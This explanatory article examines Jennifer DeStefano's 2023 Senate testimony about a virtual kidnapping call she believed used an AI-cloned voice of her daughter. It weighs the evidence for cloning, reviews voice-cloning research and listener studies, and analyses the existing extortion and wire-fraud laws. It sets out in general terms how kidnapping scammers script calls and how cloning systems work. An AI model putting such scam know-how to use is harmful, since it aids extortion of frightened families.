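# Jennifer DeStefano's 2023 Senate testimony on an AI voice-clone kidnapping scam

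## The hearing and how DeStefano came to testify

On June 13, 2023, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Scottsdale, Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee that callers had tried to extort a ransom from her that January by pretending to have kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter. She had believed the sobbing voice on the phone was her daughter's, and she told the senators that artificial intelligence (AI) had produced it. Her daughter was safe the whole time, and DeStefano paid nothing. She said that when she went to the police, they told her it was a prank call because nobody had taken the girl and no money had changed hands. She wanted Congress to attach legal consequences to such calls. The Sociable's *‘There’s no limit to the depth of evil AI can enable’* (2023) quotes her asking whether this was the future, with abuses of AI "without consequence and without regulation".

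### Virtual kidnapping before AI

Virtual kidnapping, in which callers demand a ransom for someone they have not taken, predates AI voice cloning. *San Pedro Man Extradited to Face Charges*, a 2020 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, describes how such a call usually goes. A parent answers and hears a panicked or gasping voice begging for help. The caller then says he has the child, demands a ransom, and threatens to hurt the child if the parent contacts the police. He has to get the money quickly, because the scheme fails once the parent reaches the child. According to the release, families send thousands of dollars on average before contacting law enforcement.

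The defendant in that case had been serving a murder sentence in a prison outside Mexico City. Prosecutors alleged that between September 2015 and June 2018 he and his helpers duped at least 30 victims and took payment in wire transfers, cash drops, or iPhones and iPads. Investigators believed such schemes relied on cellphones smuggled into Mexican prisons. A grand jury indicted him in 2019 on 31 counts, including 27 of extortion.

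In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017), Los Angeles police captain William Hayes counted at least 250 kidnapping-scam calls to city residents, with losses of roughly $114,000. That averages about $450 a call, so most calls presumably failed and the scammers relied on making many of them. Most callers picked an area code at random and kept dialling until somebody believed them, though some first looked up the family on social media. One mother drove through West Los Angeles following the caller's street-by-street directions, wired $4,000, and then spent hours trying to reach her daughter, who was safe.

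The scam did not need a cloned voice to work. "Just to hear a scream in the background is enough to get almost anybody," Hayes said. A Los Angeles police sergeant got one of these calls in 2015, in which a woman screamed "Daddy, help me." He did not recognise the voice, but he admitted that fear quickly overtook his doubts. He did check with his daughter's school before paying. A good clone would remove the one clue he had, the unfamiliar voice.

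### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning means using AI to produce new speech that sounds like a particular person, from recordings of that person. There is a convenient marker for what researchers could do at the time of the call, because Microsoft published a paper on the subject in the same month. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, presented VALL-E, a system that clones a voice from a three-second recording. It works roughly like this:

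1. Software compresses the recording into numbers. It cuts each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight codes, each of which can take 1,024 values. Three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes.
2. The user types the words that the clone should speak, and software turns them into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.
3. A model predicts which codes should come next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It treats the codes from the recording as the start of the sequence, so the continuation comes out in the same voice. It first predicts one code per slice, in order. These first codes carry coarse properties such as the speaker's identity. A second model then fills in the other seven codes, which hold the finer detail.
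4. A decoder turns the finished codes back into sound.

VALL-E does not need to be retrained for each new voice. It was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, while earlier systems were trained on 600 hours at most. Wang and colleagues credit work from 2018 with good results from three-second samples, but only for speakers like those in the training data. The older systems did much worse with unfamiliar speakers. On a five-point scale, listeners rated VALL-E's likeness to the speaker 0.93 points higher than that of the best previous system. On one of the two test sets, they found its speech as natural as real recordings.

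VALL-E also kept the emotion of the sample, so an angry recording produced angry speech. A cheerful clip from social media might therefore not produce the sobbing in a call like this one. Another method, called voice conversion, starts from another person's speech instead of typed text, keeps the words and delivery, and swaps in the target's voice. An accomplice could then supply the sobbing.

VALL-E is evidence of what researchers at a large company could do in January 2023, but not of which tools a scammer had that month.

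The technology has improved since. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes VALL-E's successor, which its developers say was the first such system to match human speech. By 2026 the samples could be even shorter. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports a test in which listeners scored the likeness at 3.87 for two-second reference clips and 4.03 for eight-second clips, so the extra six seconds raised the score by only 0.16. VALL-E also needed a transcript of the sample, but the system in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) does not. That system can also carry a voice from one language into another, and its developers tested it in 11 languages.

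Software now often finds cloned speech easier to transcribe than real speech. In the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (November 2026), a speech recogniser got 16.7% of the words wrong in real Greek recordings and 9.7% in cloned Greek speech. These error rates measure how clear the speech is, not whether it sounds like the right person. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) extends cloning to models that generate video and sound together.

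Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. A parent may be harder to fool than a volunteer in a study. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which reports experiments with unfamiliar voices, raises the possibility that the same clone would be less convincing to the speaker's friends or partner.

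In *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025), the FBI warned that kidnapping scammers now take photos from social media, alter them, and send them to the family as evidence that they hold the victim. Some set the messages to disappear so that the family has no time to notice a missing scar or tattoo.

### From the call to the Senate

DeStefano received the call on Friday, January 20, 2023. Her story became public in April, when a Phoenix television station aired it in its consumer segment, On Your Side. In *‘I’ve got your daughter’*, reporter Susan Campbell stated as fact that AI had made the voice, and she consulted two experts for background. One of them, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told her that three seconds of audio were now enough to approximate a person's voice. He added that he could not necessarily use a recording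 of someone's normal voice to clone how they sound when upset, but that "all bets are off" if he also had three seconds of the upset voice.

Campbell's other expert was Dan Mayo, second-in-command of the FBI's Phoenix office, who said scammers with cloning tools often find their targets through public social media profiles. He listed as warning signs an unfamiliar area code, an international number, and a caller who will not let you off the phone, none of which is specific to voice cloning. He advised people to slow the caller down and ask questions that only someone who had the child could answer.

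The story spread within days. *AI Voice Cloning Used in Kidnapping Scam Against Arizona Mother* (2023), an entry in an incident log kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is dated April 11. By April 13, Good Morning America had covered the story on national television in *Mom warns of hoax using AI to clone daughter's voice* (2023).

On May 18, members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2023) wrote to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer fraud. Their letter, which lists thirteen senators from both parties, doesn't name DeStefano but mentions a scammer in Arizona who had "used voice-cloning technology to duplicate the sounds of a mother's crying daughter". Their source was an April 27 article in *The Atlantic*. They asked Khan to tell them by June 20 what data the FTC had on how common AI scams were, what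 it was doing to protect older Americans, and whether it would update its educational material. The example is a slightly odd fit, since the letter is about fraud against the elderly and the Arizona case involved the mother of a teenager. But it shows how quickly one family's story had become a standard example in Washington, and that the senators treated the cloning as fact.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat who did not sit on the Aging Committee, invited DeStefano to testify. The Phoenix station 3TV/CBS 5 says in *Scottsdale mom testifies about ‘terrorizing’ AI scam* that its April report went viral and caught his attention. At the hearing, he told DeStefano that she had "opened many eyes across the nation".

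### The hearing

Ossoff chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law. A subcommittee like this can call witnesses, question them under oath and work on bills, but it cannot prosecute anyone or order local police to reopen a case. It could start work on the change in the law that DeStefano was asking for, but enacting it would take a vote of both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature.

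The hearing began at 2:30 in the afternoon in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The ranking member, meaning the senior member of the minority party, was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), a law firm's summary, the room was packed, and Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, also took part. Four witnesses testified:

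- Jennifer DeStefano, whom the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), the official hearing page, lists as "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam".
- Aleksander Madry, a professor of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who spoke about how AI lets people produce convincing falsehoods at scale.
- Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, who spoke about privacy, free expression and equal treatment before the law.
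- Geoffrey Cain, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Cain (2023), in *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism*, wrote about Chinese surveillance and the American businesspeople who had helped to build it.

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered to look or sound like a real person. Before DeStefano testified, the committee had therefore already included her explanation of the call in the title it gave her.

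Ossoff advertised the hearing with a video in which an AI imitation of his voice asked what AI would mean for freedom and safety, as Bloomberg Law's *Senate Probes AI Effect on Human Rights* (2023) reported. His opening statement, which the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Convenes Hearing on Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights* gives in full, covered civil rights, jobs, automated warfare and existential risk, as well as the hope of new drugs and better cancer diagnosis. He began with scams. He said American families now faced scams that AI had made "far more sophisticated" than ordinary spam and bogus sales calls, and he introduced DeStefano as his example in the next sentence.

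Comparing the call to DeStefano with spam makes AI's contribution look larger than it was. The obvious predecessor was the virtual kidnapping of 2015, which already had the screaming, the threats and the ransom. AI replaced a stranger's voice with one the parent knows. That is a narrower contribution than Ossoff suggested, though it may still be a serious one.

This was one of several AI hearings that the Judiciary Committee held that spring. One dealt with AI and intellectual property. On May 16, the committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology held another on rules for AI, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. Ossoff and Blackburn both took part in the May 16 hearing, according to a memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). On the morning of DeStefano's testimony, Axios' *Inside today's AI-human rights hearing* (2023) reported that the Senate was also getting its first general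 briefing on AI that day, from a professor at MIT.

The committee's page links to each witness's written statement, which can differ from what the witness said aloud. Dailymotion has a copy of the video, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2024), is S. Hrg. 118-40 and is 64 pages long. Reporters also quoted DeStefano's spoken testimony at length, including The Sociable on the day of the hearing and the technology site Gizmodo in *Mom Recounts ‘Terrorizing’ Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony*.

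## Her account of the call, and the evidence that the voice was cloned

### The call

DeStefano told this story many times in 2023, and her accounts agree on nearly every important point. The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI* quotes her testimony at the greatest length. Its wording differs slightly from other reporters' quotations, and some of the shouting is in capital letters, so it probably follows her written statement.

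*'Mom, these bad men have me'*, a CNN report by Karimi, puts the call at about 4:55 p.m. DeStefano had just pulled up outside a dance studio in Scottsdale, where a younger daughter had a rehearsal. Her 15-year-old daughter was with her father at a ski resort 110 miles away, training for a race. DeStefano nearly ignored the call because it came from an unknown number, but she answered on the last ring because unknown calls "can often be a hospital or a doctor", as Courthouse News quotes her.

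DeStefano heard a girl sobbing "Mom". She was not very worried at first, because her daughter had run into race gates and bruised herself before. She asked what had happened, and the voice said, "Mom, I messed up." Then a man told the girl to lie down and put her head back. DeStefano thought rescuers were taking an injured skier off the mountain, and she began to panic. The voice cried that "these bad men have me" and begged for help. The man then came on the line and said that he had her daughter, and that if DeStefano called the police or anyone else, he would drug the girl, sexually assault her and leave her in Mexico.

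DeStefano muted the phone and screamed for help. One mother at the studio called 911, and another used the younger daughter's phone to try to reach DeStefano's husband. The man demanded $1 million, then lowered it to $50,000 when DeStefano said she did not have the money. She asked how to wire it, but he refused because a wire transfer was traceable. He said that men in a white van would collect her and take her to the handover with a bag over her head. He threatened to kill them both if she did not bring all the cash. She stalled by muting the phone to talk to the people around her, then telling him she was still looking for the money.

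The mother who had called 911 came in and told DeStefano that the dispatcher knew of this kind of scam, but DeStefano did not believe it. She also did not believe the news that her husband had found their daughter resting in bed, because she thought she had just spoken to the girl and was "very sure of her voice", as CBN News' *'Parent's Worst Nightmare'* quotes her. Her disbelief was understandable, since the reassurance was second-hand and she had heard the voice herself. She also risked more than embarrassment, because if she wrongly decided that her daughter was safe, the girl could die.

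DeStefano changed her mind only after speaking to her daughter, and not right away. She kept asking whether it was really her daughter, because the other mother had by then told her that AI could also copy inflection and emotion, so a familiar voice no longer proved who was speaking.

She then raged at the caller, who kept threatening to kill the girl. According to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam*, she hung up and "collapsed to the floor in tears of relief". It had taken four or five minutes to establish that her daughter was safe.

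The reports conflict on some details. The Daily Wire dates the call to April, which is when the Phoenix station first broadcast her story. Karimi, Gizmodo and Fox 10 Phoenix's *AI kidnapping scam targets Arizona mother* all give January 20. DeStefano told Campbell that her daughter was "upstairs in her room", which sounds like the family home, but the room could just as well have been at the resort.

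### The harm she described

DeStefano lost no money, so she based her case for taking the call seriously on how it affected her. She testified that she stayed up all night "paralyzed in fear", wondering whether the callers knew where she and her daughter were, how they had got the girl's voice, and whether someone was stalking the family online. She said the story still made her shake months later. Karimi reports that DeStefano now rarely speaks first when she answers a call from an unknown number, in case someone records her voice for another scam.

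"Money scams have been around for thousands of years," she told the senators, but she called this "entirely different" and a "terrorising, lasting trauma". She is right that lost money is a poor measure of the harm, because a parent who pays nothing may still have spent several minutes believing that a man was about to rape and kill her child.

Most of the terror of such a call doesn't depend on AI. The Los Angeles mother who wired $4,000 went through something similar, years before cheap voice cloning. The idea of cloning added a fear that came afterwards. To clone DeStefano's daughter's voice, somebody would have had to pick out the girl and collect recordings of her, whereas callers who dialled at random and put an accomplice on the line may have known nothing about the family. DeStefano had a sleepless night partly because she believed the voice was cloned, and that belief would have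 had the same effect even if it was wrong.

DeStefano asked the senators how often they had demanded proof of who was speaking when their own child called. She said a loved one's voice is "as unique as a fingerprint", yet people hardly ever check it. According to The Sociable, she said people could no longer rely on what they hear for themselves, even when the speaker seems to be their own child. More broadly, she argued that AI was unravelling the "social fabric" by making people doubt something they had never questioned.

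The fingerprint comparison is the weak part of the argument. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices are not unique imprints, and that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without coming from that person. It cites experiments in which accent differences biased listeners' judgments of whether two recordings came from the same speaker. A familiar voice on the phone was always good evidence of who was calling, but not proof. Her practical point still holds, even if no computer was involved in her own call, because cloning makes a familiar voice worse evidence than it used to be and most families have no habit of checking.

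### Was it a clone?

The main evidence for cloning is DeStefano's certainty. She told 3TV/CBS 5 that the voice was "100% her". She also recognised the crying, and told Karimi that her daughter tries to contain herself rather than wail or scream. If the voice cried in that contained way, a stock recording of a shrieking child would be a poor explanation, but Karimi describes the voice as yelling and screaming. The younger daughter also heard the call and believed it was her sister, though listening next to her terrified mother may have influenced her.

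Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Karimi that making a reasonably good voice clone required less than a minute of audio and cost as little as $5 a month.

Reports differ on whether the daughter had public social media accounts. The Daily Wire says she had none but had given interviews for school and sports, while Karimi reports a private TikTok account and a public Instagram account with photos and videos from ski races. DeStefano could not work out where the callers had got the voice, and wondered whether they had phoned her daughter and recorded her saying hello. A few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice, so the shortage of public audio is only weak evidence against cloning.

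The sobbing is harder to explain as a clone. Kambhampati had told Campbell that cloning an upset voice might require a recording of the person while upset. Ski videos are unlikely to include one. Farid told Karimi that, as far as he knew, the software of the time could not produce the voice of a terrified child, but said he might be unaware of a tool that could.

DeStefano also described a two-way exchange. CBN News quotes her as telling a local outlet that there were "multiple back-and-forths" and that "it was a conversation". This would be hard to do with prerecorded clips but easy for an accomplice, with or without voice-changing software. But the lines that reporters quote from the call don't require much interaction. When DeStefano asked what had happened, the girl's voice said that she had messed up. When DeStefano asked again, the voice said that bad men had her. Those answers would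 fit almost any question a frightened parent might ask. Neither the voice nor the man uses her daughter's name or mentions skiing in any of the quoted lines. A caller who had studied the girl's Instagram account could have done both, and would have been more convincing.

Karimi obtained the recording of the 911 call from the Scottsdale police, and it is the only evidence from the time of the call. On it, the mother who rang 911 tells the dispatcher that the man will not let DeStefano talk to her daughter, and DeStefano shouts in the background that she wants to. So by then, at least, DeStefano was not free to question the voice. The dispatcher called it "a very popular scam" and asked whether the callers wanted gift cards. DeStefano, however, testified that 911 was familiar with an *AI* scam. The dispatcher may have mentioned AI in a part of the call that Karimi does not quote, or that mother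 may have added it. Even if the dispatcher mentioned AI, she was recognising a type of call from a short description and could not have known how the callers had made the voice.

DeStefano also testified, according to Gizmodo, that her mother had received a call in what sounded like her brother's voice, asking for money for a hospital bill after an accident. This adds very little to the evidence of voice cloning, because scammers were telling grandparents about accidents and urgent bills long before they could clone voices.

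However, nobody seems to have checked whether the voice was cloned. Karimi reported in 2023 that law enforcement had not verified whether the callers used AI. In *Experts warn of rise in scammers using AI to mimic voices*, Green and Weintraub (2023) wrote for ABC News that the scammers had "allegedly" used it, and left open "who or what" was on the line. Neither report mentions a recording of the ransom call, a forensic test or an arrest. Without a recording, a forensic test would have nothing to examine. An AFP story in The Vibes in June 2023 described the case as "now under police investigation", which is hard to reconcile with DeStefano's testimony that the police had dismissed it as a prank.

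Other sources state the cloning as fact but add no evidence. The OECD log counts the case as an AI incident because AI is "explicitly mentioned", and its summary of the case is AI-generated. Both the log entry and the witness title that the Senate Judiciary Committee gave DeStefano appear to trace back to what she heard on the phone.

### An accomplice and a frightened listener

The rival explanation is an ordinary virtual kidnapping, with a woman or a recording doing the crying. *Are scammers using AI voice cloning to fake kidnappings?* (2023), a question posted on a forum for sceptics in the week the story broke, asked why scammers would find and clone a particular child's voice when a generic clip of a terrified child and the power of suggestion would do. The news reports only repeated the victims' belief that the voice was right. One commenter suggested an actor with a similar voice and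 a few adjustments to the pitch.

Frank on Fraud's *No One Believes She Was Victim Of An AI Clone Scam* describes the same dispute over a mother in Illinois who had paid a ransom. A moderator of a Reddit forum on scams told her that many people sound alike over the phone because it carries such a narrow range of sound, and that emotion makes listeners misidentify voices. Others replied that a scammer could type answers into a cloning service and play them back almost in real time.

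A virtual kidnapping in 2022 shows that suggestion alone can partly convince a victim. Sheratan Johnson told an AARP podcast that she heard a voice crying "Mommy" and, in complete shock, thought it might be one of her children. But she "wasn't quite sure", whereas DeStefano had no doubt. This difference supports the conclusion that the voice DeStefano heard was cloned.

DeStefano's certainty that she heard her daughter is weaker evidence of cloning because of how her case came to public attention. If scammers play the same recording of a sobbing girl to hundreds of parents, a few of those parents will have a daughter who sounds very much like her, and they are the ones who will swear to the voice and whose stories will reach the news. Karimi also reports that the FBI had not seen a rise in virtual kidnappings since cloning tools spread. This doesn't rule out cloning, since scammers could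 have switched methods without making more calls, but it doesn't support the idea of a new AI-driven wave.

### Experiments on cloned voices

Listening experiments give some idea of how much a parent's certainty is worth. Barrington and colleagues, one of whom is Farid, cloned 220 speakers with a commercial tool and recruited 604 listeners online. About half of the listeners heard two clips in a row, with different words, and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI. These are the medians across listeners:

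| What the listener heard | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two different speakers with similar voices | 11% |

The last row bears on the accomplice theory. Even when software paired each speaker with the most similar other voice in the set, listeners mistook one for the other only about one time in nine. A clone was about 7.5 times as likely as a similar-sounding stranger to pass for the right person.

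If those figures applied to scam calls, DeStefano's certainty would make cloning the likelier explanation only if scammers were using clones in more than about 12% of such calls in January 2023. Nobody knows the real share, and the figures don't apply neatly. A random accomplice would usually sound less like her daughter than the study's paired voices sounded like each other, which makes cloning more likely. But fear, a bad phone line and the expectation of hearing one's own child all make an accomplice easier to mistake for the child. The difficulty of making a clone sob in 2023 also makes an accomplice more likely.

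The other listeners in the study heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI. They judged 67% of the real voices and about 39% of the clones to be real. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted speech and 57% for scripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to get a longer, less scripted answer. DeStefano heard only a few short lines in the voice before the man took over. The researchers add that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, and that people in real situations may be easier to fool.

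*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found an even smaller gap. In one experiment, 50 listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human. When another 50 heard the same voices mixed with more obviously artificial ones, the figures were 70% and 72%. But the conditions favored the clones. The researchers made each one from about four minutes of recordings, had it read a sentence from a passage about rainbows, and edited out breaths and other noises. They ran the tests in October 2024, 21 months after DeStefano's call.

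*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used conditions closer to a real scam. Listeners heard the same scam scripts from human speakers and AI voices, with urgency, pauses and stumbles added. The paper concludes that the cues people use to judge whether a voice is authentic are falling behind what the software can do. This finding concerns whether a voice is human, whereas DeStefano had to judge whether the voice was her daughter's.

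*The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites a study of political speeches in which people correctly identified AI-made audio about 72% of the time. Evidently, listeners can still mistake a fake for a voice they know from television. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better than that, but the people in the study were not listening under a threat to the speaker's life.

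## Her call for punishment, and whether the call was already a crime

After she hung up, DeStefano called the police to ask what could be done about the men who had threatened her. According to her written statement, they told her it was a prank call, that such calls happen often and she was probably not in danger, though they could not guarantee it. By her account, they offered to have an officer call her, which would have meant another call from an "unknown" number. She summed up their position as "no actual crime had been committed", because the callers had not kidnapped anyone or received any money.

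### What she asked for

DeStefano asked around her community and heard similar stories. Neighbours described ransom calls that came from their children's own phones, and bags of money driven halfway to Mexico. One mother heard what she took to be her son's voice, using his unusual nickname, and rang his school in a panic. He was safe in class, and the school told her that "this happens all the time". DeStefano also said in her statement that the authorities usually told victims they could do nothing. Nobody seems to have checked these stories, but they explain why she saw the reply she got as typical.

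DeStefano argued that "the longer this form of terror remains unpunishable", the worse it will become. This is a good argument, because a scammer who dials hundreds of parents fails with most of them. If the police open a case only when somebody pays, he faces no penalty for the failed calls and can keep dialling until one works. She wrote that before hanging up she had thought of letting the men go through with abducting her, and wondered if that was what it would take to have "a pursuable criminal offense".

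Her request to Congress was much vaguer, and she didn't name a bill, an offence or an agency. In her written testimony, she objected to the abuse of AI "without consequence". When she spoke, she added "without regulation", according to The Sociable, and The Independent reported that she wanted legislation to provide both. Regulation of AI would mostly bind companies, while consequences for a ransom call would fall on the callers. It would be unfair to expect a victim to draft a statute, and she told the senators that containing AI was "not an easy task".

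She came closest to a concrete proposal in her interview with 3TV/CBS 5, where she repeated the police's reasoning and said "that needs to change". Ossoff seemed to agree, telling the station that "what was done to Ms. DeStefano should be a crime" and predicting that Congress and state legislatures would look for statutes to amend.

### The offences that already existed

The call to DeStefano was almost certainly a crime. The Senate Judiciary Committee described her as the victim of an "Extortion Scam", and extortion was illegal long before voice cloning existed. At least six existing offences are worth comparing with the call, including three on threats and ransom from the U.S. Code's *§ 875. Interstate communications*.

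| Offence | What the offender does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ransom demand, § 875(a) | Demands a ransom for the release of a kidnapped person | Up to 20 years |
| Federal extortion by threat, § 875(b) | Threatens to kidnap or injure someone, intending to extort money | Up to 20 years |
| Federal threat, § 875(c) | Threatens to kidnap or injure someone, whether or not for money | Up to 5 years |
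| Federal wire fraud, § 1343 | Uses a phone or other wire to carry out a scheme to get money by false pretences | Up to 20 years |
| Arizona theft by extortion, § 13-1804 | Gets or seeks property by threatening death or serious injury | Class 2 felony, the second-highest grade |
| Arizona threats by electronic communication, § 13-2916 | Knowingly terrifies or threatens a person by threatening physical harm, including by phone | Class 1 misdemeanor, the highest grade below a felony |

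Section 875(a) covers demands for ransom for "any kidnapped person", and no one had been kidnapped. A prosecutor could try to argue that the caller's claim was enough, but the plain wording is against it. If this were the only relevant law, the police reply would have been reasonable.

Section 875(b), which covers extortion by threat, fits much better. The man threatened to assault the girl and to kill her and her mother, and he did it to extort money. The U.S. Code makes it an offence to transmit such a threat with that intent. The text does not require that the victim pay or that the caller be able to do what he threatens, so the fact that the girl was safe is no defence.

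One element of the federal offence is uncertain, which is whether the call travelled in interstate or foreign commerce. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1069. Overview of Pertinent Provisions*, that includes any phone call that crosses a state or national border. The callers used a withheld number, and nobody has said publicly where they were. The federal offence applies if they were in Mexico or Nevada, but if they were in Phoenix, prosecutors would probably have to rely on state law.

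A caller who threatens to hurt someone commits an offence under Section 875(c), even if he meant the call as a prank and did not want money. The Supreme Court held in *Elonis v. United States* (2015) that carelessness is not enough for a conviction, but a caller who wants a mother to believe he will kill her child intends his words as a threat. The offence carries up to five years in prison.

**Wire fraud** addresses the other half of the police reply, that no money had moved. Under the U.S. Code, a person commits it by devising a scheme to get money by false pretences and then sending "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds" across state or national borders to carry it out. In this call, the pretence was that the men had DeStefano's daughter, and the sounds were the sobbing. The crime is complete when the sounds are sent, even if the victim pays nothing. In *Neder v. United States*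 (1999), the Supreme Court said that the federal fraud statutes do not require proof of damages.

Prosecutors might not need the law of attempt, which punishes people for trying to commit a crime. If they did, the U.S. Code's *§1349. Attempt and conspiracy* (2011) sets the same penalties for attempted fraud as for the completed offence, and Counsel Stack's *Attempt and conspiracy* shows that the wording is still in force. A conspiracy charge would also be useful, since at least two people may have been working together.

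Both laws predate the January 2023 call. Congress created the wire fraud offence in 1952 and last amended it in 2008. Section 875 descends from a 1934 law and was last amended in 1994.

**Arizona law.** State law does not require the call to have crossed a border. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-1804. Theft by extortion; classification*, a person commits the offence by "obtaining or seeking to obtain" property through a threat, so the demand for $50,000 is enough. Because the man threatened death, it would be a class 2 felony. Prosecutors again would not need to charge an attempt, although Arizona defines attempt broadly. The Arizona Legislature's *13-1001. Attempt; classifications* covers "any step in a course of conduct planned to culminate" in a crime. That could conceivably include arranging to pick DeStefano up if the men really meant to come, though nobody knows whether they did.

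The lesser Arizona offence, set out in the Arizona Legislature's *13-2916. Use of an electronic communication to terrify, intimidate, threaten or harass*, counts as committed either where the call began or where somebody received it. Receipt in Scottsdale would therefore satisfy the location rule, wherever the caller was.

Under the current wording of these laws, the failed call looks like at least one serious felony. The San Pedro extortion case is a partial precedent, but the alleged victims there had paid, so it doesn't show that prosecutors would pursue a call that brought in no money.

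None of the six offences mentions AI. They apply equally whether the girl's voice was a clone, a recording or an accomplice's, and nobody has established which it was. A new crime of extorting money with a cloned voice would be harder to prove in DeStefano's case than the existing crime of extorting money, because the prosecutor would need evidence of how the callers made the voice, and there seems to be no recording of it.

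### Why a crime can still go unpunished

DeStefano was wrong about the law but right that nobody was going to punish the men who called her, because they were hard to find.

Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, had already been through something similar in February 2020. In *Modern Scams*, Schildhorn (2023) told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that he got a call from someone in tears who he believed was his son. The caller said he had hit a pregnant woman's car and was under arrest, and that his father should call a public defender named Barry Goldstein. "Goldstein" said bail was high. A supposed courthouse clerk confirmed the case number and said the judge had cut bail to $90,000. "Goldstein" then asked for $9,000, payable at kiosks that turned out to handle bitcoin. Schildhorn was driving to the bank when his real son appeared on a video call.

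He kept Goldstein waiting while he looked for help. The Philadelphia police told him they would not get involved because he hadn't lost any money, even though he was willing to cooperate and Goldstein was still texting him to hurry up. The FBI knew about the scam, but said that the callers used untraceable burner phones and that nobody could recover a bitcoin payment once a victim had made it.

Schildhorn inferred that AI had cloned his son's voice because he could think of no other explanation. That was a bolder inference in 2020 than in 2023, when the tools were better. His point about enforcement doesn't depend on whether he was right about the cloning.

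His complaint was also more precise than DeStefano's. He had worked on securities fraud cases, and he told the senators that there was "no one to sue" and that law enforcement lacked the tools to deal with burner phones and bitcoin, not that the scam was legal. After *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran his story on its front page, dozens of people who had lost money called to ask him what they could do. He could only suggest that they publicise what had happened and ask their banks to question customers about unusual cash withdrawals. If that is typical, DeStefano would not have got much further by paying. The police had a reason to close her file quickly because "no money was transferred", but they still would not have known who had called if she had paid.

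Anyone investigating her call would have faced the same problems. A phone company can often see more about a withheld number than its customer can, but that information may lead only to a prepaid phone or an internet calling service. If the caller was abroad, a city police department could not arrest him and would need federal and foreign help to get his records. Investigators would find that effort hard to justify for one call in which no money was lost, especially when they have cases in which someone has lost their savings. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center receives a few thousand complaints a day.

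By insisting on cash in person, DeStefano's callers took one risk that Schildhorn's avoided. Unless the pick-up was a bluff, somebody had to be near Scottsdale to collect the money, and the police could have arrested that person at the handover. DeStefano had been stalling in the hope that officers would arrive, but the chance was gone once she lost her temper with the men, as most parents would have.

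The part of her argument that holds up is the case for taking reports of failed calls seriously. A single report is nearly useless, but fifty might share a phone number, a script or a pick-up point, and could lead to a ring that has also taken money from other people. If officers tell people who report these calls that no crime has occurred, the reports never reach anyone who could compare them. 3TV/CBS 5 reported that Ossoff had vowed to investigate what happens when people report such scams, which was a more promising idea than outlawing conduct that was already a crime.

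### New laws and rules

Most of what regulators and legislators have done since 2023 would not have helped her much.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law restricts robocalls, meaning calls that use automatic diallers or artificial or recorded voices, and generally requires the consent of the person called. The ruling might apply to DeStefano's call if the sobbing was an AI clone. The law's older wording would cover a recording, but the law would not cover a live accomplice. Its penalties are civil, and its consent requirement is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to threaten to murder a teenager.

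The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties from people who pose as a business or a government body. It would likely cover the fake courthouse in Schildhorn's case. It does not cover DeStefano's callers, who posed as kidnappers and as a 15-year-old girl. In February 2024, the agency had proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, a change relevant to her case.

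The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures or videos of someone without their consent, including AI deepfakes. It also requires online platforms to remove them on request. The Act does not cover the call DeStefano received, because it involved a voice rather than images and the callers published nothing.

The NO FAKES Act, which is closer to the subject, would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and to sue those who make or share them without permission. Blackburn, the ranking member at DeStefano's hearing, was among the senators who reintroduced it in April 2025. Such a law would in principle let the family sue over a cloned voice, but, like Schildhorn, they would have "no one to sue."

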